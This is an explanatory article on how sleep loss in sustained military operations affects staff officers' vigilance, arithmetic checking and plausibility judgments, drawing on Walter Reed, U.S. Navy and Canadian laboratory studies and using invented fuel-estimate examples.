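# Sleep loss in sustained military operations and staff officers' ability to catch errors

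## What a military staff checks and how sleep loss affects the mind

Military operations often run through the night, and both the people who plan and direct them and the people who fight lose sleep. Since the 1950s, military laboratories have studied how sleep loss affects the ability to watch, calculate and decide. Much of this research concerns sentries, gunners and pilots, but it is also relevant to staff officers, whose duties include catching errors in figures, messages and claims before a commander acts on them.

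### Staff work in a headquarters

A staff is the group of officers and soldiers who help a commander gather information, make decisions and turn those decisions into orders. They work in a command post, the unit's headquarters. The U.S. Army's *Commander and Staff Organization and Operations* (2015), a manual since replaced by a newer edition, lists command post tasks such as maintaining a shared picture of the situation, keeping estimates up to date, writing and sending out orders, and coordinating with higher, lower and adjacent units. It also lists sleep plans, under administration, with security and feeding schedules.

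A battalion reports its position, how many of its vehicles still run and how much fuel it has left. Each staff section uses such reports to maintain a running estimate, a continuous assessment of whether the operation is going as the commander intends and whether the force can support what comes next. In Small Wars Journal's *Staff Processes in Large-Scale Combat Operations Part 2* (2025), Army trainers who observe headquarters during exercises complain that staffs too often give commanders raw data instead of conclusions. In their example, if the facts are two, four and three, the commander needs the sum, nine, but staff members must be able to show their work when someone wants to verify it.

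That is sensible advice for a busy commander, but it leaves the staff to catch mistakes. A commander who sees only the nine cannot tell that the four should have been a six. The trainers also want staffs to update their estimates continuously instead of once or twice a day, so some of the checking will happen at night.

### Three kinds of checking

Suppose a brigade is to move at dawn and a logistics officer has the night shift. At 0200 a fuel estimate comes in. It lists 38,000, 41,000 and 27,000 litres for three battalions and gives the total as 96,000. It also has the tankers crossing the river by a village bridge that actually spans a different river, ten kilometres east of the route. An hour later a one-line correction arrives among some two hundred routine messages, raising the third battalion's requirement to 35,000 litres.

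Spotting the correction takes vigilance, which means watching or listening for rare signals over a long period. The message is clear to anyone who reads it, so a staff officer would miss the correction only by not reading the message as it scrolled past.

An officer can catch the wrong total with a number check, which means recomputing a figure or comparing it with its source. The three original figures add up to 106,000 litres, so the estimate is 10,000 litres short. The procedure is fixed, and the officer knows when it is finished. But the result is correct only if the inputs are, so an officer who corrects the total but has missed the later message will still send 8,000 litres too little.

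Catching the error about the bridge takes a plausibility check, a judgment about whether a claim fits what one already knows of the situation. Arithmetic will not reveal the error, the sentence reads well, and the grid reference has the right number of digits. If the writer copied the mistake from an earlier order, comparing the two documents will only seem to confirm it. The officer has to recall the terrain unprompted. Once someone thinks to look at the map, the check takes seconds. The same is true whether a captain or an AI agent (a language-model system that carries out a task in several steps and delivers a product) drafted the estimate.

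To say how well somebody checks, one has to count two kinds of mistake. An objection to a wrong estimate is a hit, and letting a wrong one pass is a miss. An objection to a correct estimate is a false alarm. Take 100 estimates of which 10 contain an error, and compare these invented checkers:

| Checker | Hits (of 10) | Misses | False alarms (of 90) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects to everything | 10 | 0 | 90 |
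| Objects to nothing | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Rested officer | 8 | 2 | 9 |
| Tired officer A | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Tired officer B | 5 | 5 | 9 |

An officer who objects to every estimate catches every error but doesn't help the commander tell which estimates are wrong. One estimate in ten is wrong, and the same is true of the estimates this officer objects to. An officer who never objects gives the commander no information either. The rested officer's objections are informative because 8 of the 17 estimates they object to are wrong, compared with 2 of the 83 they let through.

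The two tired officers catch the same number of errors for different reasons. Psychologists distinguish these reasons with a measure called d′ ("d-prime"). They calculate it by converting the hit rate and the false-alarm rate into units of the normal distribution and subtracting the second from the first. When the two rates are equal, d′ is zero. The rested officer scores about 2.1, tired officer A about 2.3 and tired officer B about 1.3. So A can still tell good estimates from bad but has become reluctant to object, while B has lost some of the ability to tell them apart. An order to speak up might help A but would do little for B except add false alarms. Researchers who count only the errors people caught cannot tell which of these two changes they have found.

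### Operations with little sleep and with none

*Effects of Continuous Operations (CONOPS) on Soldier and Unit Performance* (Belenky, Krueger and colleagues, 1987), a research review for the U.S. Army, takes two definitions from an Army field manual. Continuous operations are land combat in which soldiers have some chance to sleep, even if the sleep is brief or broken, while sustained operations give them no chance. The reviewers expected any continuous operation to include sustained periods. Many later authors use "sustained" for any long operation with little sleep. Under Soviet doctrine of the time, a unit fought for two or three days without rest before a fresh unit replaced it. The reviewers judged that the U.S. Army could not rotate its troops this way and would have to keep tired units going on whatever sleep they could get.

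Experimenters reproduce the two situations separately. In total sleep deprivation, volunteers stay awake for a set number of hours. In sleep restriction, they sleep less than they need night after night.

The evidence on how much sleep restriction people can tolerate has shifted. Belenky and colleagues estimated that performance falls fast below 4 to 4.5 hours of sleep a night, and thought that most adults could give up 1 to 2.5 hours a night for months without harm on most tasks. The Institute of Medicine's *Monitoring Metabolic Status* (2004) cites a later experiment in which losing even two hours a night lowered vigilance, with no sign of adaptation after seven days. Both claims may be true, because vigilance is more sensitive to sleep loss than most tasks are. The vigilance result matters more for someone whose job is to notice things.

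Soldiers also don't usually begin an operation fully rested. *Sleep in the United States Military* (Good, Brager and colleagues, 2019) cites two studies in which 72% and 69% of service members slept less than six hours a night. In a national survey of Americans, 28% slept six hours or fewer.

### What sets alertness

Most sleep researchers explain the rise and fall of alertness through two processes. One is a pressure to sleep, which builds with time awake and falls during sleep. The other is the body clock, which runs on a cycle of about 24 hours whether or not a person has slept. Alexander Borbély proposed this two-process model in 1982 and, in *The two‐process model of sleep regulation* (2022), described it as still a major framework for the field.

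In the model, sleep pressure rises more slowly with each hour awake. Dijk (2026), in *Human data at odds and in confirmation of the two-process model*, gives the time constant of the 1984 version as 18.2 hours. If we assume for simplicity that pressure starts at zero, it reaches 1 − e^(−t/18.2) of its ceiling after t hours awake, which is 58% after 16 hours, 73% after 24 and 89% after 40. The curve describes slow electrical waves in the sleeping brain, which the model uses as its marker of pressure. Because it does not describe mistakes at a desk, its flattening does not imply that a second night awake does little harm.

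By Dijk's account, forty years of human experiments have upheld the core of the model and corrected some of its details. The clock's push towards wakefulness peaks in the evening, rather than in the afternoon as the original papers had it, and the two processes constantly influence each other instead of simply adding up. Because of the evening peak, an officer who got up at 0600 may feel quite capable at 2100, despite fifteen hours of accumulated pressure. That feeling is a poor guide to how capable the officer will be at 0400, when the pressure is higher and the clock no longer opposes it.

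Belenky and colleagues place the circadian low, the low point of the body clock, between 0300 and 0600. The Institute of Medicine describes a study of pilots in flight simulators in which brief involuntary sleeps increased tenfold between 0400 and 0600, when the pilots also made the most errors. It also cites research on civilian night workers, who make more errors than day workers when reading meters, a task similar to checking numbers. The body clock adjusts slowly, so an officer moved to the night shift still works through this low on the first nights.

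Sleep pressure and the body clock do not fully explain what happens over a week of short nights. In *Sleep deprivation, vigilant attention, and brain function*, Hudson, Van Dongen and Honn cite evidence of a third, slower process that shifts the set point of sleep pressure over days and weeks. They argue that this process causes attention to worsen from one restricted night to the next.

### Lapses, lowered arousal and lost motivation

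Sleep loss harms performance by three routes, according to Belenky and colleagues, and the nature of the task decides how much each one matters.

The best-known mental effect of sleep loss is the lapse, a brief failure to respond. One review describes lapses as "microsleeps" of one to ten seconds during which performance stops, and they become more frequent the longer a person stays awake. Laboratories usually count lapses with the psychomotor vigilance test. *The Theta Paradox* describes a ten-minute version in which a person watches a rectangle on a screen. Every two to ten seconds, a running millisecond counter replaces the rectangle, and the person presses a button to stop the count. A response slower than half a second counts as a lapse, and one faster than a tenth of a second counts as a false alarm, because nobody reacts that quickly to something they have seen. A lapse on this test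 may therefore be only a slow response rather than a microsleep.

MIT's *This is your brain without sleep* describes an experiment by Zinong Yang, Laura Lewis and colleagues on the fluid that surrounds the brain. They found that after a bad night, waves of fluid flow typical of sleep can occur while a person is awake, and that attention fails while a wave passes.

Belenky and colleagues describe a tired person between lapses as awake but in a steady state of lowered arousal, less able to keep attention on what matters. They compare a sentry with someone who has to calculate or plan. The sentry's task requires little thought, so the sentry does it well enough between microsleeps, while the planner performs worse the whole time. By the same reasoning, lapses are the main threat to the officer watching for the fuel correction, but the officer who ought to wonder about the bridge may fail to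 do so even while wide awake and reading every word.

The third route is through lower mood and motivation. Effort and interest make up for some lost sleep, but the reviewers insist that they never make up for all of it. A less motivated checker could skip the optional second look or, like tired officer A, let doubtful things go because objecting means an argument and more work.

It is debatable how separate these routes are. *Sleep deprivation and vigilant attention* (2008) reports that sleep loss slows responses generally, and notes that many theorists regard vigilant attention as the basis of more complex thinking. If they are right, sleep loss harms judgment partly by impairing the attention that judgment depends on.

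Only experiments on each kind of check can show which suffers most from sleep loss, because the general features that make a task vulnerable don't settle the question. Long tasks suffer more than short ones. The Institute of Medicine cites studies in which the effects of fatigue grew much more pronounced once a task ran beyond 15 to 20 minutes, and Hudson and colleagues note that sleep loss speeds up the normal decline of attention during a watch. Tasks without feedback also suffer more, and checking provides very little feedback, since an officer who passes a wrong total may hear nothing until the tankers run out of fuel. Well-practised tasks hold up better, which should help simple addition. Plausibility checks should be more vulnerable because they depend on short-term memory and a sequence of mental steps. However, interesting tasks often hold up better than dull ones, and a puzzling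 claim about a bridge is more interesting than the two-hundredth routine message.

### Speed, accuracy and pace

Researchers often score mental work by throughput, the number of correct answers per unit of time. A rested person who gives 40 answers a minute and gets 95% right has a throughput of 38. If the same person, when tired, gives 28 answers a minute and still gets 95% right, throughput falls 30% to 26.6, but a report on accuracy alone would show no change.

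Throughput can mislead in the other direction. Someone who keeps up the 40 answers a minute while accuracy drops to 66.5% also scores 26.6. The slow worker makes 1.4 errors a minute and the fast one 13.4. For a commander waiting on a fuel figure these are very different assistants, so a reported fall in throughput needs its two components beside it before it says anything about errors. (The Walter Reed laboratory put the fall at roughly a quarter for each day without sleep.)

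Which of the two patterns appears depends largely on who controls the pace. In self-paced work, where tired people set their own speed, they mostly fail by finishing late. In externally paced work, where a clock, a queue or another person sets the speed, they mostly fail by making errors or leaving work incomplete. Belenky and colleagues contrast two lines of research on arithmetic. Tired people who could take their time slowed down but stayed accurate. When the experimenter fixed the rate, performance on addition broke down quickly.

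Nobody times a staff officer's checks, so a tired officer can slow down to protect accuracy, but only while there is time to spare, and slowing down uses up that time. If twelve estimates arrive each hour and a rested officer needs four minutes to check one, the work takes 48 minutes and leaves some slack. If throughput then falls by 30%, each check takes about 5.7 minutes and the same twelve take almost 69. The officer can start to skim or let the backlog grow by more than one estimate an hour, which cannot continue for long with a briefing at 0600.

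### Who took part in the studies

Few of these findings come from staff officers. The studies in the 1987 review followed British parachute platoons, American tank crews and helicopter pilots, artillery teams from the 82nd Airborne Division, and laboratory volunteers at screens, some of whom handled simulated messages like those a brigade headquarters receives. Students are common subjects in other studies. Three decades later, Good and colleagues still found few studies of service members on operational work schedules. They explain that the mission comes first and researchers cannot keep interrupting it to collect data. They therefore draw on research on nurses, firefighters and other civilian shift workers.

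Belenky and colleagues conclude that people with command and control duties are among the first to become ineffective without sleep. This is largely an inference from the kind of thinking such duties require, and it could overstate or understate the effect. Practice and strong motivation give experienced officers some protection. But they also work for longer stretches than most test sessions last, with more interruptions, and on problems that have no answer key.

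## The Walter Reed laboratory studies of arithmetic and attention

Adding up figures is among the easiest of a staff officer's nighttime tasks to reproduce in a laboratory. Much of the early work on it came from the Walter Reed Army Institute of Research, the U.S. Army's medical research laboratory near Washington. A group there around the psychologists Harold Williams and Ardie Lubin began studying sleep loss in the mid-1950s, when experimenters still had trouble showing that it harmed thinking at all.

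### Pauses rather than wrong answers

*Sleep Loss and Its Effects on Performance* (Naitoh, 1969), a review for the U.S. Navy, traces the puzzle of why sleep-deprived people can show no decline on tests back to 1896. That year, two researchers at the University of Iowa kept three people awake for 90 hours and found no dependable change in their reactions or memory. A later team kept three people awake for 65 hours and also found no consistent effect on tasks including mental multiplication. The volunteers were obviously sleepy outside the testing room, so the experimenters supposed that they were making a special effort during the tests.

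Earlier experimenters had mostly checked whether answers were right, while the Walter Reed group counted missing and very late answers. Others had already noticed such gaps. In one experiment, four people who had been awake for 65 hours paused more often while alternately adding and subtracting, but their mistakes had no apparent relation to how long they had been awake. Another researcher, Bjerner, recorded brain waves during a self-paced reaction test. The person's pulse dipped when an answer took more than twice as long as usual, and the recording showed a brief sleep when it took five seconds or more.

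These results led to the Walter Reed lapse hypothesis, which holds that a sleepless person works normally between lapses, and that the lapses become longer and more frequent as time awake increases. Johnson and Naitoh (1974), in *The Operational Consequences of Sleep Deprivation and Sleep Deficit*, a review for NATO, cite the psychologist Donald Broadbent's comparison of a tired man to a worn motor that misfires, runs normally for a while and then falters again. The hypothesis predicts that noise, exercise, a change of task and feedback on performance will help prevent lapses, and that automatic sequences of responses will hold up fairly well. It also predicts that performance on many tests will worsen in the early morning.

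Naitoh reproduces a recording from the Navy's laboratory in San Diego that clearly shows a lapse in the middle of a sum. A man lay in bed with his eyes closed, adding seven to a running total and pressing keys to report each result. When rested, he attempted six additions in half a minute. After two nights without sleep, he managed three, with irregular gaps between them. He still knew how to add seven, and after a gap he could resume from the last total he remembered.

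Williams himself came to doubt that lapses explained everything. He and his colleagues read people lists of 25 words. The listeners wrote down each word as they heard it and then corrected any they had missed, so every word had registered. People who had been awake for 31 hours still recalled fewer words a moment later, which suggested that sleep loss had interfered with forming the memory. This matters for number checks, because carrying a subtotal down a column, or a figure from one page to another, requires remembering it for a few seconds.

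### Addition at a set speed

Pauses do little harm to accuracy when people can work at their own pace. In one of the Walter Reed tests, people added pairs of single digits on paper for three minutes at their own speed. After 28 hours awake they attempted fewer sums, but even after 68 hours their accuracy had not fallen as much.

Williams and Lubin then set the pace themselves by playing tape recordings of digit pairs to add, starting at one pair every two seconds and speeding up in steps to one a second. At the slowest rate, two nights without sleep made no detectable difference. At one pair every 1.25 seconds, tired people completed fewer sums. Presumably the slower rate left enough time to catch up after a short pause.

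The experimenters also made the task harder without speeding up the tape. They went back to one pair every two seconds but asked people to add a further fixed number to each sum in their heads. A single night without sleep then produced an effect. Belenky and colleagues' statement that externally paced addition degrades rapidly therefore holds only when keeping up with the task takes nearly all of a person's mental capacity. At an easy pace, two nights without sleep can produce no visible effect.

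Sleep-deprived people can keep self-paced work accurate only for a limited time. In *Performance Decrement as a Function of Total Sleep Loss and Task Duration* (1969), 11 Navy enlisted men did a long addition test on four normal days and then on two days without sleep. On the first sleepless day, they were attempting fewer sums after 10 minutes, but a loss of accuracy was detectable only after 50. On the second, the drop in output appeared after 6 minutes and the loss of accuracy after 10. With only 11 men, a small loss of accuracy could easily go unnoticed, so these times are not thresholds at which errors begin. Still, on both days the men slowed down before they started making more mistakes, and the interval between the two shrank from 40 minutes to 4.

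The San Diego laboratory obtained a similar result when it had people add columns of five two-digit numbers for an hour and told them not to sacrifice accuracy for speed. Both the number of sums and their accuracy fell significantly. The claim that self-paced arithmetic stays accurate therefore holds only for a limited time, and a long night of checking can last longer than that.

### Seventy-two hours without sleep

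David Thorne and colleagues at Walter Reed reported the study behind the laboratory's best-known figure in 1983. Volunteers stayed awake for 72 hours and took a set of computer tests every hour that included letter search, addition, logical reasoning, memory and vigilance. *Dynamic changes in work/rest duty cycles in a study of sleep deprivation*, by Babkoff, Thorne and colleagues, evidently describes the same experiment, with ten participants. The designers meant the tests to take about half of each hour and leave the rest free.

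As people tired, they took longer over the same tests, and by the end of the third day they had no free time left and were working without a break. They could set their own speed in the arithmetic, and they slowed down to keep their answers right. In *The Effects of Sleep Deprivation on Performance During Continuous Combat Operations*, Belenky, Penetar and colleagues sum up the results as a 25% fall in useful mental work, by which they mean throughput, for every 24 hours awake.

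According to the 1987 review by Belenky and colleagues, throughput fell at the same rate on all the tests, including the harder ones, and mood, motivation and initiative fell with it. The decline was roughly linear, with a daily rise and fall that followed body temperature. An officer may therefore perform worse at 0400 than the average for that many hours awake, and better at noon, even after eight more hours awake.

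If throughput falls at a constant rate and accuracy holds, each night without sleep adds more time to a job than the one before. When throughput drops by 25 percent of its rested level every 24 hours, a job that takes 20 minutes when rested takes about 27 after 24 hours awake, 40 after 48 hours and 80 after 72. Babkoff, Thorne and colleagues likewise observed that time on the tests rose at an accelerating rate.

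The 80 minutes, however, are hard to reconcile with the rest of the experiment. After three days, half an hour of tests took about an hour, so people were working at half speed, whereas a steady loss of 25 percentage points a day would have left them with a quarter of their throughput. Accuracy may have fallen by then, or tests of fixed length may have hidden some of the slowing. If each day instead removed a quarter of what was left, people would finish with 42%, which is closer to half. The two calculations give similar results for the first two days (75% and 50% against 75% and 56%), so the 25% figure is a reasonable guide for that period but doubtful afterwards.

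The design also confounded sleep loss with workload, as Babkoff, Thorne and colleagues point out. Volunteers who worked more slowly lost their rest breaks, so by the third day the group was both sleepier and more heavily worked than on the first. Performance declined faster in Canadian experiments that gave people continuous work from the start.

Losses were smaller in a 48-hour experiment by Morgan and colleagues, which Johnson and Naitoh describe. Participants combined arithmetic with monitoring lights, solving codes and identifying targets. Their performance stayed close to normal for about 18 hours, fell to roughly 80% of normal towards the end of the first night, recovered somewhat the next day and dropped to 67% during the second night. These scores come from a different mixture of tasks and do not measure throughput, so they do not contradict Thorne's. But they suggest that an officer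 planning a night shift should treat a loss of a quarter per day as an estimate from one set of tests on ten volunteers.

### Checking a table with and without a deadline

Suppose a rested officer needs 20 seconds to verify each total in a table of sixty, or 20 minutes for the whole table. Suppose also that the officer's speed then falls as Thorne's figure implies, while accuracy holds.

| | Rested | 24 hours awake | 48 hours awake |
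|---|---|---|---|
| Time to finish with no deadline | 20 min | 27 min | 40 min |
| Totals checked in 30 minutes | all 60 | all 60 | 45 |
| Totals checked in 20 minutes | all 60 | 45 | 30 |

With no deadline, the officer finishes the table but takes longer. With 30 minutes, the first sleepless night has no effect that anyone else would notice, much as the slowest tape hid the effects in Williams and Lubin's experiment. With 20 minutes, an officer who works carefully leaves a quarter of the totals unread after one night and half after two. If the wrong totals are spread evenly through the table, the officer misses the same fraction of them. An officer who tries to finish the table in that time has to spend less time on each total than the sum now takes, and the paced experiments suggest that more sums will then go unfinished.

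These figures overstate the accuracy of an officer working without a deadline on the second night. Forty minutes of continuous addition is well beyond the 10 minutes after which the Navy men's errors became detectable on their second sleepless day. On the first night, the 27 minutes of work is within the corresponding limit of 50 minutes. Extra time therefore probably improves accuracy after one lost night and helps much less after two, at least for someone who works straight through.

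The figure of sixty totals also holds only if the officer does nothing else. Every radio call or question from a colleague uses up the same spare time, and a tired officer has less of it.

### A week of short nights

Few staffs go 72 hours with no sleep at all, so planners have tried to extend Thorne's data to short nights. Belenky, Penetar and colleagues describe a computer model that used the data to predict how many accurate rounds an artillery company could fire each day on four, five, six or seven hours of sleep. In the model, the company that slept four hours had three more hours to work than the one that slept seven, and for two or three days it fired more. After that it fired less, and its output kept falling. The model relied on results from people who had not slept at all, so finding out what short nights do required restricting people's sleep and testing them.

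Gregory Belenky, Nancy Wesensten and colleagues at Walter Reed studied sleep restriction and recovery in *Patterns of performance degradation and restoration during sleep restriction and subsequent recovery* (2003). They assigned 66 volunteers to spend three, five, seven or nine hours in bed each night for seven nights, with 16 to 18 people in each group. Everyone then had three recovery nights of eight hours in bed. The researchers measured attention with the psychomotor vigilance test, in which slow button presses count as lapses. Dorrian, Rogers and Dinges explain in *Psychomotor Vigilance Performance* that scores on many other tests vary too much, both between people and within one person, to track performance well over many days.

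| Hours in bed | Speed of response over the week | Lapses | After three nights of eight hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Fell steadily | Rose steadily | Quick improvement after the first night, then no more, still below the starting level |
| 5 | Fell, then levelled off | Rose | No recovery |
| 7 | Fell, then levelled off | No rise | No recovery of speed |
| 9 | No change | No change | No change |

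The seven-hour group's results should worry a headquarters most, because most soldiers would call seven hours in bed a decent night, and it still slowed people down. People's speed eventually levelled off, but below where it started. The researchers proposed that the brain adapts to short nights by lowering its capacity, and that it takes several days of normal sleep to raise it again. This would explain why the people with the mildest restriction showed no recovery, and why the three-hour group improved only to about the level of the five- and seven-hour groups.

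Later work supports the finding that recovery is slow. In *Impact of chronic sleep restriction on sleep continuity*, volunteers spent between five and six hours in bed a night for three weeks, and their vigilance had not fully returned after nine nights of recovery sleep. One long night in bed after a hard week should therefore make a staff officer a better watchkeeper the next day, though probably not a rested one. It is uncertain how much of this applies to arithmetic, because pressing a button more slowly is very different from getting a total wrong.

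In 2023 Walter Reed, working with the National Institutes of Health and the National Intrepid Center of Excellence (a military centre for brain injury), began a longer study of people who regularly sleep five hours or less. The U.S. Defense Health Agency calls it the most comprehensive study of chronic sleep loss ever attempted and says one aim is to find out whether any harm is still detectable a month later. No results appear to have been published as of December 2026. The U.S. trials registry has what looks like the study's entry, *CNS Correlates of Extended Sleep Restriction*, which lists 13 participants and a completion date in March 2025. Walter Reed also co-hosted a military conference on sleep in June 2026. Benedek (2026) covers the conference in *At Sleep and Fatigue Management Summit, Military Experts Call Healthy Sleep a Readiness Issue* and reports that nearly 85% of deployed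 service members sleep less than seven hours a night, but mentions no findings from the study.

When results come, they may not help much with the question of number checks. The main measure in the registry is brain inflammation, assessed with PET scans, and the vigilance test is secondary. Thirteen people is also a small group for estimating how often tired people make mistakes.

### From adding numbers to finding someone else's wrong number

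The volunteers in these studies did their own sums, whereas a staff officer has to judge sums that somebody else has done. Direct evidence on how sleep loss affects that kind of checking is scarce. Naitoh set out to cover almost all the laboratory studies of sleep loss up to 1969, and the tasks he identifies as sensitive to it include adding, watching for signals, remembering words and reacting to a series of lights. None of them involves checking a finished calculation.

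How far the addition results apply to staff work depends on how the officer checks. The safest way is to cover the printed total, add the figures again and compare. If an officer checks 100 totals this way, ten of them wrong, and gets 95% of their own sums right, they will wrongly flag four or five of the 90 correct totals. They will catch nearly all of the ten wrong ones, because they would miss an error only if they made a mistake that gave the same wrong total. If tiredness cut the officer's accuracy to 85%, there would be 13 or 14 false alarms and still hardly any misses. Poor arithmetic therefore mostly wastes time for an officer who really recomputes, and a second addition will usually resolve a disagreement.

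This is fairly good news, but it rests on the total being covered. The people in the laboratory never saw an answer before they had worked it out. An officer usually does, and may stop adding once the sum seems to be heading towards the printed figure. Nothing in the addition experiments shows whether sleep loss makes that more likely. (Whether tired people know when their own sums are wrong is another matter again.)

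Many officers scan the column for anything odd without recomputing it. This is more like searching than adding. The closest laboratory task is one Naitoh describes from San Diego, in which people crossed out every X in pages of ten-letter nonsense words. They worked at their own speed and were told to be both quick and accurate. After sleep loss, they missed more Xs.

So a task with no time pressure still produced omissions, perhaps because readers don't notice their own lapses. Someone who drifts off in the middle of an addition has no answer to write down and must go back, but someone who drifts off while reading can continue to the next line without realising they missed anything. If so, a tired officer is more likely to miss an error when reading through a table than when adding it up again, even with no time limit. However, the experiment involved no arithmetic, and an X is much easier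 to recognise than a wrong total.

Judging whether a string of letters is a real word is closer to proofreading. Babkoff, Genser and colleagues (1985), in *The effects of progressive sleep loss on a lexical decision task*, gave people this test during 72 hours without sleep. They separately measured lapses, d′ (the ability to tell words from non-words) and bias (the tendency to favour one answer). Lapses became more frequent as sleep loss accumulated, while bias varied with the time of day. If checking totals works the same way, an officer's readiness to question a total could change between midnight and dawn, regardless of whether the total is correct.

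One older experiment, described by Johnson and Naitoh, did include staff work. Senior officers aged 49 to 64 alternated rifle fire with simulated staff duties during 72 hours of continuous activity. For the staff duties, they wrote down tape-recorded data, interpreted it on a map and extracted information on request. Their shooting held steady for three days because they had started at a slow rate and kept to it, whereas a younger group that fired much faster got worse each night. Johnson and Naitoh give no scores for the staff duties, which would have been more useful here than the shooting results.

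Smithies, Toth and colleagues (2021), in *The effect of sleep restriction on cognitive performance in elite cognitive performers*, reviewed 14 studies of people in demanding occupations such as soldiering, flying and medicine after one to seven nights of short sleep. Their scores on simple vigilance tests got worse, but their performance on dull tasks from their own jobs did not necessarily get worse. Performance on more engaging tasks mostly did not suffer, except when people had to shift their attention flexibly. These findings suggest that a logistics officer who is short of sleep may have trouble checking a column of fuel figures, because the task is as dull as a vigilance test, but that familiarity with the work may give some protection.

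## The Canadian simulation of a brigade command post

On a night shift, a duty officer adds columns and scans tables, but also reads messages, keeps the map current and works out when units will arrive. Angus and Heslegrave (1985) describe a laboratory version of this job in *Effects of sleep loss on sustained cognitive performance*. Volunteers did it for 54 hours without sleep. The researchers worked at Canada's Defence and Civil Institute of Environmental Medicine, where they were starting a research programme on brigade command posts.

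The volunteers were 12 female students at the University of Toronto, not officers. They were aged 19 to 24 and earned about $4 an hour. Half were very fit and half were not, because the researchers also wanted to know whether fitness protects people against sleep loss. Belenky and colleagues report that it made no material difference. The students had one day to learn the military terms, procedures and tests. They slept from 2300 to 0700 and began work at 0900, so at any point they had been awake two hours longer than they had been working.

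Each student worked alone in a small room with a table, a computer terminal and a wall map of the battle area. The experimenters removed every clue to the time of day. They watched the students on closed-circuit television and woke anyone who fell asleep.

### Six hours of the night shift

The 54 hours consisted of nine identical six-hour blocks. The block that began at 0300 on the first night went roughly like this, though the times varied because each student worked at her own pace:

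| Time | Work |
|---|---|
| 0300–0435 | Four 15-minute spells of message handling, with one-minute tests before and after each |
| 0445–0550 | Ten-minute tests of reaction time, subtraction (an easy and a hard version), encoding and decoding, logical reasoning, and memory for digits |
| 0600–0735 | Message handling and one-minute tests again |
| 0755–0855 | A short listening test, a list of word pairs to learn, a 30-minute vigilance test, and recall of the word pairs |

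The breaks were for eating, drinking and using the toilet, but each student also spent five minutes of one break plotting grid references on a second map. About once an hour, each student rated her own fatigue, sleepiness and mood. Messages took up about two hours in every six, and tests took up most of the rest.

### One message

Two numbers near the top of the screen showed how many urgent and routine messages were waiting. There were eight routine messages for every urgent one, and the student had to open urgent messages first. A new message arrived about every 95 seconds during the first part of each spell, so a 15-minute spell had five or six messages, with a little over two and a half minutes for each.

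For urgent messages, the participant had to decode a unit's resources from four letters into six digits. Routine messages were more varied. She might have to say where a unit was or what it intended to do, choose the best unit for a task, make calculations about equipment, or estimate a time of arrival.

In an invented example, a message reports that a battalion is moving to a new position at 20 kilometres an hour and asks how long the journey will take. The student finds both positions on the wall map, measures 15 kilometres between them and types 45 minutes. She then moves the battalion's pin, writes a summary on a card and files it in a box. She cannot open the message again, and later messages will ask about things that only the cards record. If she writes 54 minutes on the card instead of 45, a correct calculation several hours later will start from a wrong figure.

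This resembles staff work much more than adding pairs of digits does. However, the student had no colleague to ask and no commander waiting for an answer, and had not learned from an earlier career what a normal march looks like.

### How far performance fell

Angus and Heslegrave express the main results as a percentage of each test's rested score:

| Test | After about 24 hours | After about 48 hours |
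|---|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 57% | 26% |
| Vigilance | 66% | 38% |
| Encoding and decoding | 72% | 41% |
| Reaction time | 76% | 43% |

The four tests average 68% after one night without sleep and 37% after two. The second figure is well below the 50% that the Walter Reed rule of a 25% loss per day would predict.

In the reasoning test, the student read a sentence such as "A is preceded by B", looked at a pair of letters beside it and pressed a key for true or false. This was a simple check of a claim against evidence, similar to an officer's comparison of a summary with the original message. At 57% of the rested rate, comparisons that would take a rested person 20 minutes take 35, and at 26% they take 77. Because the letters were always on the screen, the test cannot show whether a tired person would think of evidence that nobody had put in front of them, as an officer must do to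 realise that a bridge is on the wrong river.

For the vigilance test, students listened to a tone every two seconds for half an hour and pressed a key when one was slightly shorter than the rest. About one tone in nine was short. The results cover only nine students because equipment failures lost some of the data for the other three. The percentages are again shares of a rested score, not of the signals. Someone who caught 75 signals in 100 when rested would have caught about 50 after one night and 28 or 29 after two. Angus and Heslegrave do not report false alarms for this test, so nobody can calculate d′ or tell whether the students heard the difference less well or had become more reluctant to press the key.

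### Why the decline came in steps

According to Belenky and colleagues, performance fell in two steps. It stayed near the rested level for the first 18 hours of work, until about 0300, then fell to 70% over the next six hours. It held there for 18 hours, through the following day and evening, then fell to 40% in the early hours of the second night and levelled off.

Both falls coincided with the circadian low. The reviewers say that this part of the night "harvests" a deficit that has been building up all along. Under the two-process model, the body clock may roughly offset the growing sleep pressure during the day, so that performance drops only at night, when the clock no longer does so. The same two processes, in different proportions, could also explain the Walter Reed group's steady decline with a daily rise and fall.

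In most earlier studies, people recovered noticeably on the day after a lost night, but the students barely did. Angus and Heslegrave suggest that hard mental work had used up the reserve that normally helps people do better in daytime. They also acknowledge that six hours between tests is too long to time the falls in performance exactly, but the hourly ratings and message times followed much the same pattern. Because every student got up at 0700, the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of the time of night from that of the number of hours awake.

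Periods of level performance may mislead a headquarters supervisor more than the declines do. At 2300 on the second evening, the students were still working at about 70% of their rested rate, as they had been since breakfast. A steady decline from full performance to 40% after 48 hours would have put them at about 52% by then. A supervisor judging by the previous twelve hours would have thought them tired but stable, a few hours before the steepest part of the second night's decline.

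### Slower answers and wrong answers

All the tests in the table except vigilance were self-paced. On these tests, the declines were mostly in the number of correct answers per minute, while the number of wrong answers per minute changed little. A larger share of the answers was therefore wrong, so the familiar pattern in which tired people slow down to protect their accuracy only partly explains the results.

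Suppose a rested person gives 10 right answers and half a wrong one each minute on the reasoning test, so that about 5% of the answers are wrong. After two nights, the right answers fall to 2.6 a minute. If the number of wrong answers per minute stays the same, about 16% are wrong. An officer checking 100 statements would get about 16 wrong instead of about five, and take more than three times as long.

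These figures are invented, and the experiment does not settle whether the share of wrong answers on the reasoning test rose in this way. For the share to stay at 5%, errors would have had to drop from 0.5 to about 0.13 a minute, a change that would be hard to detect among 12 people who made few errors to begin with. On the reaction test, however, a larger share of responses must have been wrong at 0500 on the second night, because errors went up while correct answers fell to less than half the rested rate. *Summary of the Performance Effects of Sustained Operations* (Gawron, 2015) also lists more errors on vigilance and reaction-time tasks among the effects of long military operations.

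Angus and Heslegrave report only how long the message task took, although it should have been the best source on errors because it included the map reading, resource calculations and arrival times. Many of the answers were matters of judgment, and one mistake could cause others before an experimenter could correct it, so they analysed processing time separately from accuracy. They occasionally asked the students for the map coordinates of particular units but give no scores for the answers.

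Processing times followed much the same pattern as the test scores. The students got faster until about 2100 on the first day as they learned the job, slowed down during the first night, held steady until about midnight on the second night and then slowed dramatically. The urgent decoding questions provide a cleaner measure because they were all alike and the students had already practised the skill. The students did not get faster at these questions early on, but they did slow down later.

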